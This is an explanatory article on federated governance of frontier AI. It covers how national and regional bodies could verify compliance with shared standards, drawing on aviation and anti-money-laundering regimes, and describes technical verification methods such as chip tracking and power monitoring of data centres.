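# Federated AI governance: national and regional verification bodies under shared global standards

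## What a federated system of AI verification is

Federated AI governance is a way of overseeing advanced AI in which countries and regions keep their own legal powers but accept common rules. Independent bodies check whether developers follow the rules, and authorities elsewhere rely on their findings. Verification means gathering and checking evidence of whether a party follows an agreed rule. Enforcement means deciding what to do about a breach, and may be someone else's responsibility. A verification node is any national, regional or private body that checks compliance and reports findings that others rely on; the term describes a function and is not an official title.

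As of December 2026, no complete system of this kind exists for AI. There are proposals for one, some institutions do part of the work, and older regimes do comparable work for nuclear material, chemical weapons, aircraft and banks.

### One model, four jobs

In a hypothetical federated system, a company in country A trains a frontier model, one at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. A, B, C and some other countries have agreed that no developer may release a model that gives an untrained person substantial help in making a biological weapon. A's verifier, a government institute, has pre-release access, meaning permission to test the model before release. After a month of tests, it reports that the model passes. A regional body to which A and B belong then reviews the report. Its staff read the test protocol, check that the institute tested the version the company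 means to sell, and rerun a sample of the tests. Under an arrangement called mutual recognition, B has agreed to accept findings that pass this review instead of repeating the tests itself. C, which is outside the region, may rely on the finding, ask to send its own people, or keep the model off its market.

This example involves four jobs: setting the standard, gathering evidence, judging whether the evidence shows compliance, and enforcing the standard. Gathering evidence and judging it are separate jobs. Suppose A's institute finds that the model raises untrained volunteers' success rate at a harmless stand-in task from 20% to 35%. That result is evidence, but someone still has to judge whether a 15-point increase amounts to "substantial help". If the standard doesn't give a number, A and C can read the same result and reach opposite conclusions in good faith.

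Each job can sit at any level:

| Job | National | Regional | Global |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting standards | A's legislature writes the rule into law | Members of a region adopt one code | A treaty fixes a minimum for everyone |
| Gathering evidence | A's institute tests the model | A regional team reruns a sample | International inspectors visit data centres |
| Judging compliance | A's regulator certifies the model | A regional board confirms or overturns the certificate | A treaty council finds a state in breach |
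| Enforcing | A's courts fine the company | The region closes its market to the model | Member states apply agreed trade limits |

A federation need not carry out every function at the same level. It could set its standard globally, gather evidence nationally, judge compliance regionally and leave enforcement to national courts. A good verification method does not settle how the other functions should work. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) leaves to future work what powers an international institution should have, how it should handle violations and which responses would be proportionate.

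Verification can examine states or AI systems. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) defines it as any process by which member states can assess each other's compliance with an agreement. A "Prover" tries to show that it complies, and a "Verifier" draws conclusions from the evidence. A brief from the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, which CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI* summarises, is instead about checking how developers trained AI systems, what the systems can do, and whether anyone tested them properly. A federation needs both kinds of check. Country A's institute examines the company, while countries B and C want to know whether that institute is competent. An international body could focus mainly on the second check and judge whether a country's rules and regulator meet a standard, which is called jurisdictional certification.

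### Why the question arises for AI

B could in principle test every model itself, but few countries have the means to do this for frontier AI. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, cite an estimate of total AI investment of $763 billion for the United States, $97 billion for China, and $46 billion for France and Germany together. Skill and hardware are also unevenly spread. Hatheway (2026) writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that nearly 80 percent of the world's AI computing power is privately owned, and that most of the researchers able to evaluate frontier systems work for the companies that build them.

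GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* argues that national and regional rules fall short on their own because AI's harms and supply chains cross borders. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a country that hosts developers and takes precautions alone may still face the same hazards from other states' systems, having weakened its own industry for nothing. Other countries therefore want assurance about its models, while it has little reason to bind its companies unless it can see what its rivals are doing.

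### Between a world agency and a loose network

A single world agency with its own inspectors is one way to give both of them that assurance. Kerry and colleagues recount that UN Secretary-General António Guterres and three of OpenAI's founders have called for something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA uses accounting, monitoring and inspections, together called nuclear safeguards, to check that no state diverts nuclear material to weapons. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that 22 political leaders asked UN members in September 2026 to explore a new institution for AI.

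The national AI testing institutes have had a network since November 2024, with ten members, but it is much looser than a federated system. *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, a British government release from the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, describes the network's work as exchanging knowledge and aligning practice. That description includes no obligation for members to accept each other's test results.

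*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) treats centralisation as a spectrum, with world trade near one end, under the World Trade Organization, and environmental treaties much nearer the other. A federation belongs somewhere in the middle, and it differs from the other arrangements in how far jurisdiction B must rely on a finding by jurisdiction A's verifier. In a loose network, B may ignore the finding. Under a world agency, B can largely ignore A's verifier because the agency sends its own inspectors. In a federation, B has promised in advance to rely on the finding as long as A's verifier meets agreed conditions, and B has an agreed way to contest the finding if it doubts that those conditions were met.

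The label "federated" is not a reliable guide to whether a proposal meets this test. The Atlantic Council's *Want AI you can trust?*, a commentary from July 2026, calls for "a federated network of institutions" built on common reporting standards, shared methods and regular measurement of what each country can do. Nobody in that design declares a breach, so it is closer to a loose network. The World Economic Forum (2025) has published a scheme with a shared core of technical standards and a local layer of rules for sectors such as health or defence. It divides up standard-setting but leaves the other three jobs unassigned. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) comes closer to a federation, though it doesn't use the word. It proposes a treaty that sets a threshold for compute, the processing used to train or run AI. Above the threshold, developers would face mandatory audits of their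 models, information security and governance, and an international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits.

### The case for federation

The political argument for a federated system is that governments may not accept anything stronger. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that he wanted "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI, as LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reported. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed in November that states could pursue different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Common rules with national checking would fit both statements. They would also fit the way law works, because a national body can act under a statute that lets it demand documents and enter premises,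 and a company can take it to court. A foreign inspector has such powers only so far as the host government grants them.

Protecting secrets is another reason to have each country's own institute do the checking. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which produced the study by Harack and colleagues, says an ideal scheme would show each side that the other follows the rules while letting both keep their most important secrets. If only A's institute handles the model, the model never has to leave A. Spying and satellite pictures need nobody's permission, but they are a poor substitute. Harack and colleagues think these methods can reveal the broad shape of a country's chip and power infrastructure, but not reliably what the machines are computing.

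Members of a federation can also build things that none could build alone. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of rules for AI models in use, names shared certification authorities and mutual recognition of cryptographic attestations, which are digitally signed records of, for instance, which model ran on which machine. Officials in C can check the signature remotely once C has agreed whose signature to trust and which keys are valid.

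Kerry and colleagues argue that having several centres of effort makes a system more resilient because it avoids a single point of failure. Cihon and colleagues similarly argue that a decentralised arrangement would collapse only if all its institutions failed at once. With a single agency, lobbyists also need to influence only one body. But Cihon and colleagues add that powerful actors have the resources to send people to every forum and small ones do not, so decentralisation does not reliably prevent capture.

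### The case against

Uneven rigour is the hardest objection to answer. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that jurisdictions agree on the names of mechanisms but diverge in stating thresholds. Twenty-three provisions in its sample set up safety institutes, standards programmes and the like without imposing a mechanism on anyone. The test in the invented case, which measures what a model adds to what a user could already do, appears twice in the sample, once in the European Union and once in Britain. A and C could therefore both have an institute and a law on "evaluation" but mean quite different things by the word.

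Companies can exploit such gaps. Kerry and colleagues, who favour a distributed system, concede that divergent regulation can enable a race to the bottom, and United Nations University gives the same warning about uncoordinated layers of governance. Mutual recognition makes this worse if members adopt it before their verification is equally rigorous, because a lax finding in one member then gives access to the markets of all.

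Duplication has more mixed effects. Cihon and colleagues point out that separate institutions must each hire machine-learning experts, who are in short supply. Poorer states also struggle to attend every meeting. Kerry and colleagues see some duplication as useful because it creates natural experiments in governance. Both views can be right, depending on the task. Having ten countries write ten standards is mostly wasteful, but a second test of a dangerous model may catch what the first one missed.

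Critics usually fault world bodies for reaching agreement slowly. Cihon and colleagues recall that 19 countries took 8 months in 1947 to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs, while 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut in the round that began in 1986. A few like-minded countries could start a federation sooner, but they would still have to negotiate the common standard and renegotiate it whenever the technology outgrew it. If they saved time by leaving out the United States or China, the federation would have no authority over most of the developers whose work prompted it.

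### The arithmetic of independence

The value of a second or third test depends on whether the verifiers make the same mistakes. The probabilities below are invented to illustrate this.

Suppose a model breaks the rule and three verifiers examine it, each with a 0.6 probability of catching the breach. If their errors are independent, all three miss it with probability 0.4³ = 0.064, so at least one catches it with probability 0.936. If all three instead rely on the same data, which the company selected, or on the same narrow access, whatever misleads one misleads the others, and together they catch the breach with probability 0.6, the same as one alone. If they depend on a common source in half of all cases and work independently in the other half, the probability is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.936 = 0.768.

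In practice, verifiers are most likely to fail together by losing access to the models they test. In autumn 2026 the Trump administration told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute, until US authorities had judged the models secure. Having more foreign institutes would not have helped during the ban, because it applied to all of them. The administration reversed course in October, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that anyone reliant on another's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

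The result is worse still if the developer may choose its verifier. Suppose three verifiers would catch a breach with probabilities 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. If all three examine the model independently, the probability that at least one catches the breach is 1 − 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.944. A developer with something to hide will choose the weakest verifier, which reduces the probability of detection to 0.3 across the whole system, including in B and C if they have promised to accept any member's finding.

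The largest American developers now have something like this choice. Six companies that signed a voluntary accord with the White House have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Fathom proposes instead that a government authorise a marketplace of private verifiers, independent of both industry and the state. If developers could choose any authorised verifier, the minimum standard for authorisation would matter more than the quality of the best verifier. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests ways to keep auditors from becoming too close to their clients, such as public registers of conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods for staff who move between auditor and client, and limits on selling the client other services. It also notes that many experts in the field hold equity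 in the AI companies.

More verifiers also raise more false alarms. If each wrongly reports a breach in 5% of clean cases, three independent verifiers raise at least one false alarm in 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, of them. If 50 models in 1,000 break the rule, the three verifiers flag about 47 of those and about 135 of the 950 clean ones, so only about one flagged model in four is a real breach. Requiring two verifiers to agree cuts false alarms to under 1%, but it also lowers the chance of catching a real breach from about 94% to about 65%, which removes most of the benefit of having three. It seems better to let one alarm trigger a closer inspection and to penalize only the breaches that inspection confirms. Arms control uses challenge inspections for this purpose, which one state requests to settle a suspicion about another.

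A federation can therefore be much better than a single verifier or no better at all, depending on arrangements that its founding documents may barely mention. Five questions bring them out, for AI proposals and older regimes alike:

1. Who appoints the verifier? In the invented case A's government does; under the White House accord the companies hire their own. Whoever appoints can usually also replace.
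2. What may it see? A month with the finished model is one thing, and access to training records, staff and data centres is another.
3. How do others check its findings? They may rerun tests, send observers, inspect the verifier itself, or simply take its word.
4. Who declares a breach? One alarm may be enough, or it may take a vote, and the accused state may have a seat among the voters.
5. What follows? A declared breach may lead to a fine, a closed market or a referral to a higher body, or to nothing beyond the declaration.

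## Certifying countries instead of companies

Country B can rely on country A's verifier only if someone has checked that the verifier is competent. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization (IAIO) to do this checking. The IAIO would certify countries and leave companies to national regulators. The proposal excludes AI that states build for their armed forces or intelligence services. Its twelve authors, two of them from Microsoft, expected arms control to be slow and thought civilian rules could come first.

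### From standard to sanction

The regime would work in six steps:

1. Member states agree on minimum standards through the IAIO, with technical help from national regulators, companies and academics.
2. Each state writes the standards into its own law. Trager and colleagues sketch a licensing system that covers frontier models above, say, 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP) of training, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips.
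3. The state's regulator licenses and monitors its companies. A country with too few experts could ask the IAIO to do the monitoring, but would still impose any penalties itself.
4. The IAIO audits the country. It checks that the law contains the standards and that the regulator can enforce them.
5. The IAIO certifies the country or refuses.
6. Other members close their markets to products that have AI from uncertified countries anywhere in their supply chains. They can also stop exporting specialised chips and other AI inputs to those countries.

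The IAIO would leave penalties to customs and export offices in the member states. Governments often shirk such enforcement because each would rather have others give up trade with the excluded country. Trager and colleagues suggest making the trade restrictions a condition of certification. A member that kept buying from an uncertified country would then risk losing its own certification, and states that wanted to exempt a country would have to organise to change the rules. The short summary on GovAI's site includes the import ban in the standards from the start, while the full report presents it as an option that members could add after some lead time. The stronger version would take more political will to launch, and Trager and colleagues concede that it could fall apart if one large market left.

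World trade rules would probably allow the restrictions. The main agreements on goods and services let governments block trade to protect life, health or essential security if they do not discriminate arbitrarily. A certificate open to every country on the same terms would help a government show that it was not just shielding its own firms. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that it is debatable whether those agreements cover AI.

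The IAIO's auditors would examine a country's laws and regulator but mostly stay out of its laboratories, so that the national regulator can keep companies' secrets from foreign officials. But the IAIO needs some of those secrets to set its standards. If a new method lets developers reach the same capability with a tenth of the computation, a model that used to need 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP would need only 2 × 10²³ and would fall below a licensing threshold of 10²⁴. To correct the threshold, the IAIO would have to learn that efficiency has improved, which the developer's home state may prefer to keep secret. Regulators could estimate the improvement from a model's training compute and test scores without learning the method. A state could also recommend a new threshold without explaining it, though other members would then have less reason to adopt it.

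Trager and colleagues suggest modelling the organisation's governance on the IAEA, whose board reserves ten seats for the states most advanced in nuclear technology. Reserved seats would give the leading AI states a reason to join, but would also let them help judge their own regulators.

### The idea since 2023

No government has founded an IAIO, but parts of the design keep reappearing. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) collected case studies of the aviation, nuclear and financial bodies, and concluded that which functions AI governance copies matters more than which institution. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, said in September 2026 that AI may eventually need a safety regime like civil aviation's, according to The Straits Times' *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety*. Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies*, an essay from the same autumn, argues for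 an aviation-style body that would keep the common standards but drop half of the IAIO's sanction, leaving export controls and access to compute to bilateral deals and smaller coalitions.

The idea also appears in work on hardware-level rules. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes how states could agree, without a formal treaty, to make cloud companies identify their customers and then review each other's performance, as they do for banks. It also points out that this would miss a company that trains a model on its own machines, since no cloud provider would be there to report it.

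The main alternative is to certify AI systems one by one. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) proposes that accredited bodies test systems against agreed standards, and that the international networks of accreditation agencies, IAF and ILAC, get the certificates accepted abroad. A careful company in a badly regulated country could then still sell its product abroad. But nobody would check what that country lets its other companies do, which is the most important thing to check if the danger is a model that never goes through certification.

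An IAIO would also have little to audit while national rules lack common thresholds and some regulators do not yet exist. In July 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* said Washington was still deciding how to design its frontier regulator, which would likely be modelled on FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) already grades jurisdictions on their rules for AI agents, in tiers from S down to D. For cross-border enforcement, it uses public searches to find evidence such as recognition agreements and market-access reviews. These searches can find rules, but they are a poor way to learn how many violations a regulator misses.

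### Aviation: auditing the regulator

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is the closest existing equivalent to an IAIO. It is a UN agency with 193 member states, and it grew out of a convention that more than 50 governments negotiated in Chicago in late 1944. ICAO writes minimum standards for international flight. National authorities license pilots, certify aircraft and inspect airlines, and ICAO audits those authorities.

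According to ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge*, the auditors check whether a state has the laws, inspectors, technical expertise and oversight systems it needs. A state's score is the share of audit questions it answers satisfactorily. In 2025, nearly eighty years after ICAO opened, the world average was 69 per cent. States scored worst on resolving known safety problems, keeping enough qualified staff, and carrying out continuing inspections. Someone reading a country's statutes would not notice these weaknesses in day-to-day work.

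Anyone can look up a country's scores in ICAO's *USOAP Results*. ICAO declares a "significant safety concern" for the most serious findings, which means the state may be unable to oversee its airlines, airports or aircraft properly. It does not necessarily mean that a given airline is unsafe.

Other states decide how to respond to audits by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs its own assessments of foreign regulators against ICAO's standards and can keep a country's airlines out of the United States. After ICAO's auditors found serious problems in Thailand in 2015, Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and the FAA downgraded Thailand at the end of that year. The FAA also downgraded Mexico from 2021 to 2023, which let Mexican airlines keep their existing US routes but not open new ones. Such a partial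 restriction is useful because a regulator that can only choose between full access and a ban will hesitate to impose the ban.

Countries that do poorly in an audit also get help. Trager and colleagues recount that after ICAO audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train its staff, and France, Britain and Singapore donated courses. Some neighbouring countries pool their inspectors in regional oversight organisations, and ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026) reports on a programme to assess those organisations too. A federation with regional verification bodies needs a similar programme, because someone has to audit those bodies as well as the countries.

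To show that such regimes work, Trager and colleagues cite a fall in aviation accidents from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers rose many thousandfold. But engines, radar and training also improved over those 75 years, and the audits only began in the 1990s. The figures are much better evidence for the aviation safety system as a whole than for auditing countries.

### Money laundering: the grey list

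The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) evaluates how countries supervise their banks, much as ICAO does for aviation, but without a treaty. The G7 set it up in 1989, and it now has about forty members. Nine regional bodies apply the same standards to almost all other countries, including MONEYVAL in Europe, the Asia/Pacific Group, and a group for eastern and southern Africa. The regional bodies evaluate their own members and adopt the reports. FATF writes the standards, reviews the quality of the reports, and decides which countries go on its lists. Of the regimes in this section, this one is closest to a federation, because regional bodies verify compliance with global standards.

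The evaluators are prosecutors, bank supervisors and financial investigators from other countries. They study the laws, visit for about two weeks, and write a draft. The government may comment on the draft before the members debate and adopt it. The evaluators give two sets of marks. The first, *technical compliance*, measures whether the country's laws and institutions meet FATF's 40 recommendations. The second, *effectiveness*, covers 11 outcomes, such as whether investigators find launderers and courts convict them. A country that orders its banks to report suspicious payments can score well on technical compliance and badly on effectiveness if the banks report nothing.

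Trager and colleagues report that compliance with FATF's recommendations rose from 36% of countries in 2012 to 76% in 2022. These figures measure only countries' laws, and the FATF review that produced them found much weaker results on effectiveness. Because nobody knows how much money criminals launder, nobody can say how far the regime has reduced it. The IAIO proposal copies FATF's effectiveness test, which is probably the best thing in the proposal. An auditor would ask whether the law forbids unlicensed training runs, how many the regulator had caught, and how it would have caught any others.

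FATF may put countries with poor marks on its "grey list", officially "jurisdictions under increased monitoring". In the fourth round of evaluations, one way a country could enter the review that leads to listing was by scoring low or moderate on at least nine of the 11 outcomes, with at least two scored low. A listed country agrees to an action plan and reports on its progress. In February 2026 FATF added Kuwait and Papua New Guinea because of weak supervision of high-risk institutions, poor reporting of suspicious transactions and unreliable records of who owns companies, according to *FATF Gray-lists Kuwait, Papua New Guinea* (2026). The list then had a little over twenty jurisdictions. FATF asks its members to take stronger measures against the three countries on its "black list", North Korea, Iran and Myanmar.

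FATF cannot make banks act on its grey list, but banks read it. In an IMF working paper, Kida and Paetzold (2021) estimated that grey-listing cuts capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average. Collin, Cook and Soramäki (2016) looked at payment messages between banks and found that listed countries received up to 10% fewer payments but sent as many as before. In both studies, the effect of listing is hard to isolate because countries are listed when something is already going wrong. Morse (2019) found that listed states were quicker to make terrorist financing a crime. This is better evidence for the IAIO than the financial effects, because the purpose of a list is to change laws.

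The burden of grey-listing falls unevenly. According to the Commonwealth Lawyers Association, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) grey-listed 22 of Africa's 54 states in its fourth round, and eight were still listed in February 2026. The association links the listings to limited institutional capacity. A similar system for AI would run into this problem sooner, because few people can test a frontier model. Free monitoring by the International AI Organization (IAIO) for countries that ask would help.

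### What the 737 MAX did to mutual recognition

Countries can use ICAO's audits to judge whether to trust each other's regulators in general, but they decide separately whether to trust a particular certificate. China's aviation law, for instance, recognises foreign aircraft certificates issued under requirements at least as strict as ICAO's minimum. In practice, the country where a manufacturer designs an aircraft certifies the design in full. Other countries then "validate" it, which means they look mainly at new or unusual features and take the rest on trust.

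The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX 8 in March 2017, and Europe's regulator, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), validated it. Boeing presented the aircraft as an update of a design from the 1960s, so there was little to flag as new. But Boeing had added software that could push the nose down when a single sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply, and late in development it gave the software more power to do so. The FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing's own employees. A panel of the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities reported in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about the software to judge it independently. Foreign regulators relying on the FAA had therefore also relied on Boeing's checks of its own aircraft.

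In March 2019, nearly all other aviation regulators stopped deferring to the FAA, a highly respected regulator, within about three days. A Lion Air 737 MAX had crashed in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines one crashed on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March, and the FAA told other authorities the same day that it still considered the MAX airworthy. Britain and the EU grounded it anyway on 12 March. Canada did so on 13 March, and the FAA followed later that day.

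An audit of the country would not have prevented this. The United States scored well above the world average in ICAO's audits, and most of the FAA's work was good. The failure involved one product and a part of the process that no foreign authority had reason to examine. Similarly, a certificate for country A is weak evidence that A's institute assessed a particular model correctly, especially if the developer chose what the institute tested.

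Regulators still recognize each other's certification work instead of repeating it from the beginning, but they now check more of it themselves. EASA refused to let the FAA approve Boeing's repairs to the 737 MAX on its behalf, and did its own design review and flight tests. It cleared the MAX in January 2021, ten weeks after the FAA, and Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until January 2023. A US law of December 2020 tightened control over manufacturers' employees who do certification work and made companies disclose more about safety-critical systems. EASA said it would examine American designs more closely in future. In January 2021, Boeing delayed its next large jet, the 777X, and cited stricter expectations from regulators around the world as one of the reasons.

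### Can trade pressure reach the leaders?

ICAO's and FATF's sanctions work best on countries that need access to foreign markets. For frontier AI, the regulators that matter most are in the United States and China, and those two countries own much of the technology that others would have to stop buying to sanction them.

The strength of the threat depends partly on how much revenue developers earn in the IAIO's member countries. Suppose a leading state's developers earn 60% of their revenue at home and 40% abroad, and members account for half of the foreign sales. Losing those markets would cost the developers 20% of their revenue, so certification is worthwhile if meeting the standard costs them 5%. If members account for only a tenth of foreign sales, the developers would lose 4% and would do better to stay out. Members must also be willing to go without the best models, which becomes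 harder as more of their own products depend on them. A ban on goods with uncertified AI anywhere in the supply chain could soon cover most of what the United States exports.

Washington has meanwhile shown that it can cut off the supply itself. *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side* (Accascina, 2026) recounts that an American export-control order took Anthropic's most capable model offline for everyone, and that two weeks later the Commerce Department released it to about a hundred American institutions. European officials could complain but had no comparable measure to use in response. The export half of the IAIO's sanction is a somewhat more promising way to put pressure on the United States, because American chip designers depend on factories in Taiwan and machines from the Netherlands and Japan, but those governments would have to be ready to use it against their main military ally. China's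 incentive is weak for a different reason. The United States already restricts its access to advanced chips, and Trager and colleagues expect certification to be necessary but not sufficient for such exports, so China could pass the audit and still not get the chips.

FATF's record with large states is not encouraging either. In 2016 its evaluators gave the United States the lowest mark for its rules on finding out who owns a company, but FATF did not grey-list it. Congress passed a law in 2021 to fix the problem, and in 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from it. FATF has suspended Russia's membership, and kept the suspension in place in February 2026 according to the AMLP Forum, but Russia is on neither of its lists. Peer pressure did move the United States, slowly and for a while, but no market closed at any point.

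The proposers respond that leading states have their own reasons to join. Their companies want one set of rules abroad, and companies under strict regulation at home tend to lobby for their competitors to face the same. A serious accident anywhere could turn the public against AI everywhere, as Chernobyl and Fukushima did with nuclear power. Trager and colleagues would also let a small group of states start and add others later. They cite Hoffman and colleagues, who found that treaties with trade or financial enforcement are more likely than others to achieve their intended effects.

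These are decent reasons for a state to want common rules, but they don't explain why it would accept an unfavourable audit. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, an essay by a former OECD official, cites FATF's founding as evidence that governments can build institutions quickly, but also describes how the 2021 deal on a 15 per cent minimum corporate tax unravelled once the United States pulled out. The IAIO's proposers worry about the same kind of exit. Trade pressure could probably bring middle-sized AI countries up to a standard that Washington and Beijing had already accepted, but it probably couldn't make either of them accept one.

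### Can audits keep up with releases?

FATF's fourth round of evaluations took about a decade, and it plans to complete the next in six years. If developers in one country release a frontier model every three months, 24 models come out between two audits six years apart. The tests the regulator was using during the first audit would be useless by the second.

Trager and colleagues reply that the audit does not have to keep up with the models, because the national regulator does that. The IAIO only has to keep the standard current and check that regulators adopt each revision. Trager and colleagues think the IAIO could revise the standard faster as a private or public-private body than as a treaty organisation, and that national regulators can respond to a violation much faster than the UN Security Council, which may end up handling nuclear cases. This division of labour is sensible, but it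 assumes that a regulator competent at one audit stays competent until the next. Staffing is one of the hardest problems for aviation regulators, even though aviation technology changes far more slowly than AI.

ICAO has moved from a fixed cycle of audits to continuous monitoring, in which states regularly supply information and auditors go where the risk looks highest. A similar system for AI could reopen a country's certificate after a serious incident, a large rise in its computing capacity, or the loss of senior testers from its institute. The certificate would still cover the regulator rather than its latest model approvals, so B would still need the power China used in March 2019 to ground one aircraft model before anyone else agreed. If a model runs on the developer's servers, B can order the company to cut off its users. If the developer has published the model's weights, the files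 needed to run it, such an order won't stop the copies people have already downloaded.

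## What an AI verifier could check

An auditor judging country A's regulator needs to know what a competent regulator could have found. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, which leaves evidence outside the developer's own files. A verifier can follow chip sales, look for data centres under construction, measure their power use, check records of computing jobs, test the model and talk to staff. Harack and colleagues concentrate on chips because physical objects are easier to control than data or algorithms. They judge that states cannot yet verify compliance with rules on what data centres compute, but could after about five years of serious effort.

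*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research institute RAND, breaks the task into four claims:

1. The operator did the computing it declared, in the way it declared.
2. That computing followed the rule.
3. Known data centres did no other large-scale computing.
4. Nobody has a large hidden cluster of chips.

A violator will exploit whichever claim the verifier checks least well, so excellent tests of declared models achieve little if nobody looks for hidden chips. The paper covers only work on the scale of thousands of chips over several months, and does not claim that a verifier could catch a small group running one copy of a dangerous model.

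| Method | What it shows | Access it needs | Readiness | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip tracking | Who holds large numbers of chips, and where | Sales records and site visits | Inspections could start now; remote location checks need safer chips | Chips sold before tracking began |
| Satellite images and power supply | Where large sites are going up | None on the ground | Available now | Disguised sites; no view of the computing |
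| Power and network sensors | Whether a known site does undeclared work | Devices on cables, racks or chips | Prototypes and simulations | False alarms and disguised work |
| Rerunning declared jobs | Whether a job ran as declared | Code, data and saved copies of the model | Research methods | Forged records and rounding differences |
| Model tests | How a model behaves | The model itself | In use at national institutes | Weak tests, or the wrong version |
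| Interviews and whistleblowers | What staff know | Private contact with staff | Could start now | Silence, if few people know |

### Following the chips

Tracking chips is easier than finding secret data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips because few companies make them and because developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites. In the simplest version, inspectors visit data centres, count the chips, and install cameras to show that none leave. This could begin immediately if host governments let the inspectors in.

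A chip could also help prove its location by answering signals from servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within a thousandth of a second means the chip is at most 150 km from the server. Each chip would sign its replies with a secret key. Scher and Thiergart think chips need better protection before others can rely on this, because anyone who extracted the key could fake the location.

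Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of finding every one. Suppose an operator declares 100,000 chips and has moved 2,000 of them elsewhere. If inspectors look for 300 chips picked at random from the register, the chance of finding all 300 in place is 0.98³⁰⁰, or about 0.2%. If only 100 chips are missing, the chance is about 74%. Sampling therefore suits a rule about large clusters. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes following random samples from the factory to the scrapyard, perhaps with an exemption for small users. Chips already in use are harder to cover because verifiers would have to trace their owners, and the paper cites an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023 alone.

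Satellite images can only supplement this tracking, because a state can disguise a building and electricity has many other uses. But disguising a building requires builders and suppliers, which increases the number of people who could report it.

### Watching a data centre from outside

AI chips could supply the most complete record of their work by logging it and signing the log, but they are not yet secure enough for this. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in the features that Intel and AMD sell for protecting computations. Manufacturers often cannot repair such faults after a chip leaves the factory, so the chips may have to be replaced. Replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

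With separate devices, a verifier does not have to trust the operator's chips. Scher and Thiergart describe a guard processor that sits beside an AI chip and compares its memory with the declared job. In 2024 they estimated that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. A verifier could also use network taps, which copy some of the data passing between chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record the traffic in and out of a cluster. Someone still has to work out whether that traffic fits the declared job, and the method does not address hidden clusters.

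Power sensors are simpler, and researchers tested them in several ways in 2026. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of idle time, training, and inference (running a finished model to answer requests). Kimpson fitted a detector to the permitted work alone, so that it would flag anything else. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained prohibited training. It also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

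These results are good, but they come from one chip running a small model, and one false alarm is too few to estimate a rate. But if 50,000 chips each raised a false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive about 5,700 an hour. They could respond only when many chips raised alarms at the same time, which a large training run should cause.

The detector also depends on clean recordings of the permitted work. If an operator contaminates them, the detector can miss hidden training without any sign of a problem, so the verifier has to control the recording sessions tightly. Kimpson reports on two other studies from 2026, whose detectors learned from labelled examples of training. They reached 97% and 98% accuracy, but one detected only 43% of training disguised in a way that was new to the detector.

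A verifier is more likely to get a meter on a building's power supply than a probe on every chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated such a meter. In a large training run, the chips calculate together and then exchange results about once a second, so the site's power rises and falls in a rhythm. When the simulated operator did not try to hide training, the method caught at least 96% of runs with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The best disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but a full day of monitoring still caught at least 87% of runs disguised this way. In small training experiments, hiding also required 93–267% more compute to produce an equally good model. All the power data was simulated, and other machines with a similar rhythm would also set off the alarm.

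### One site's accounts

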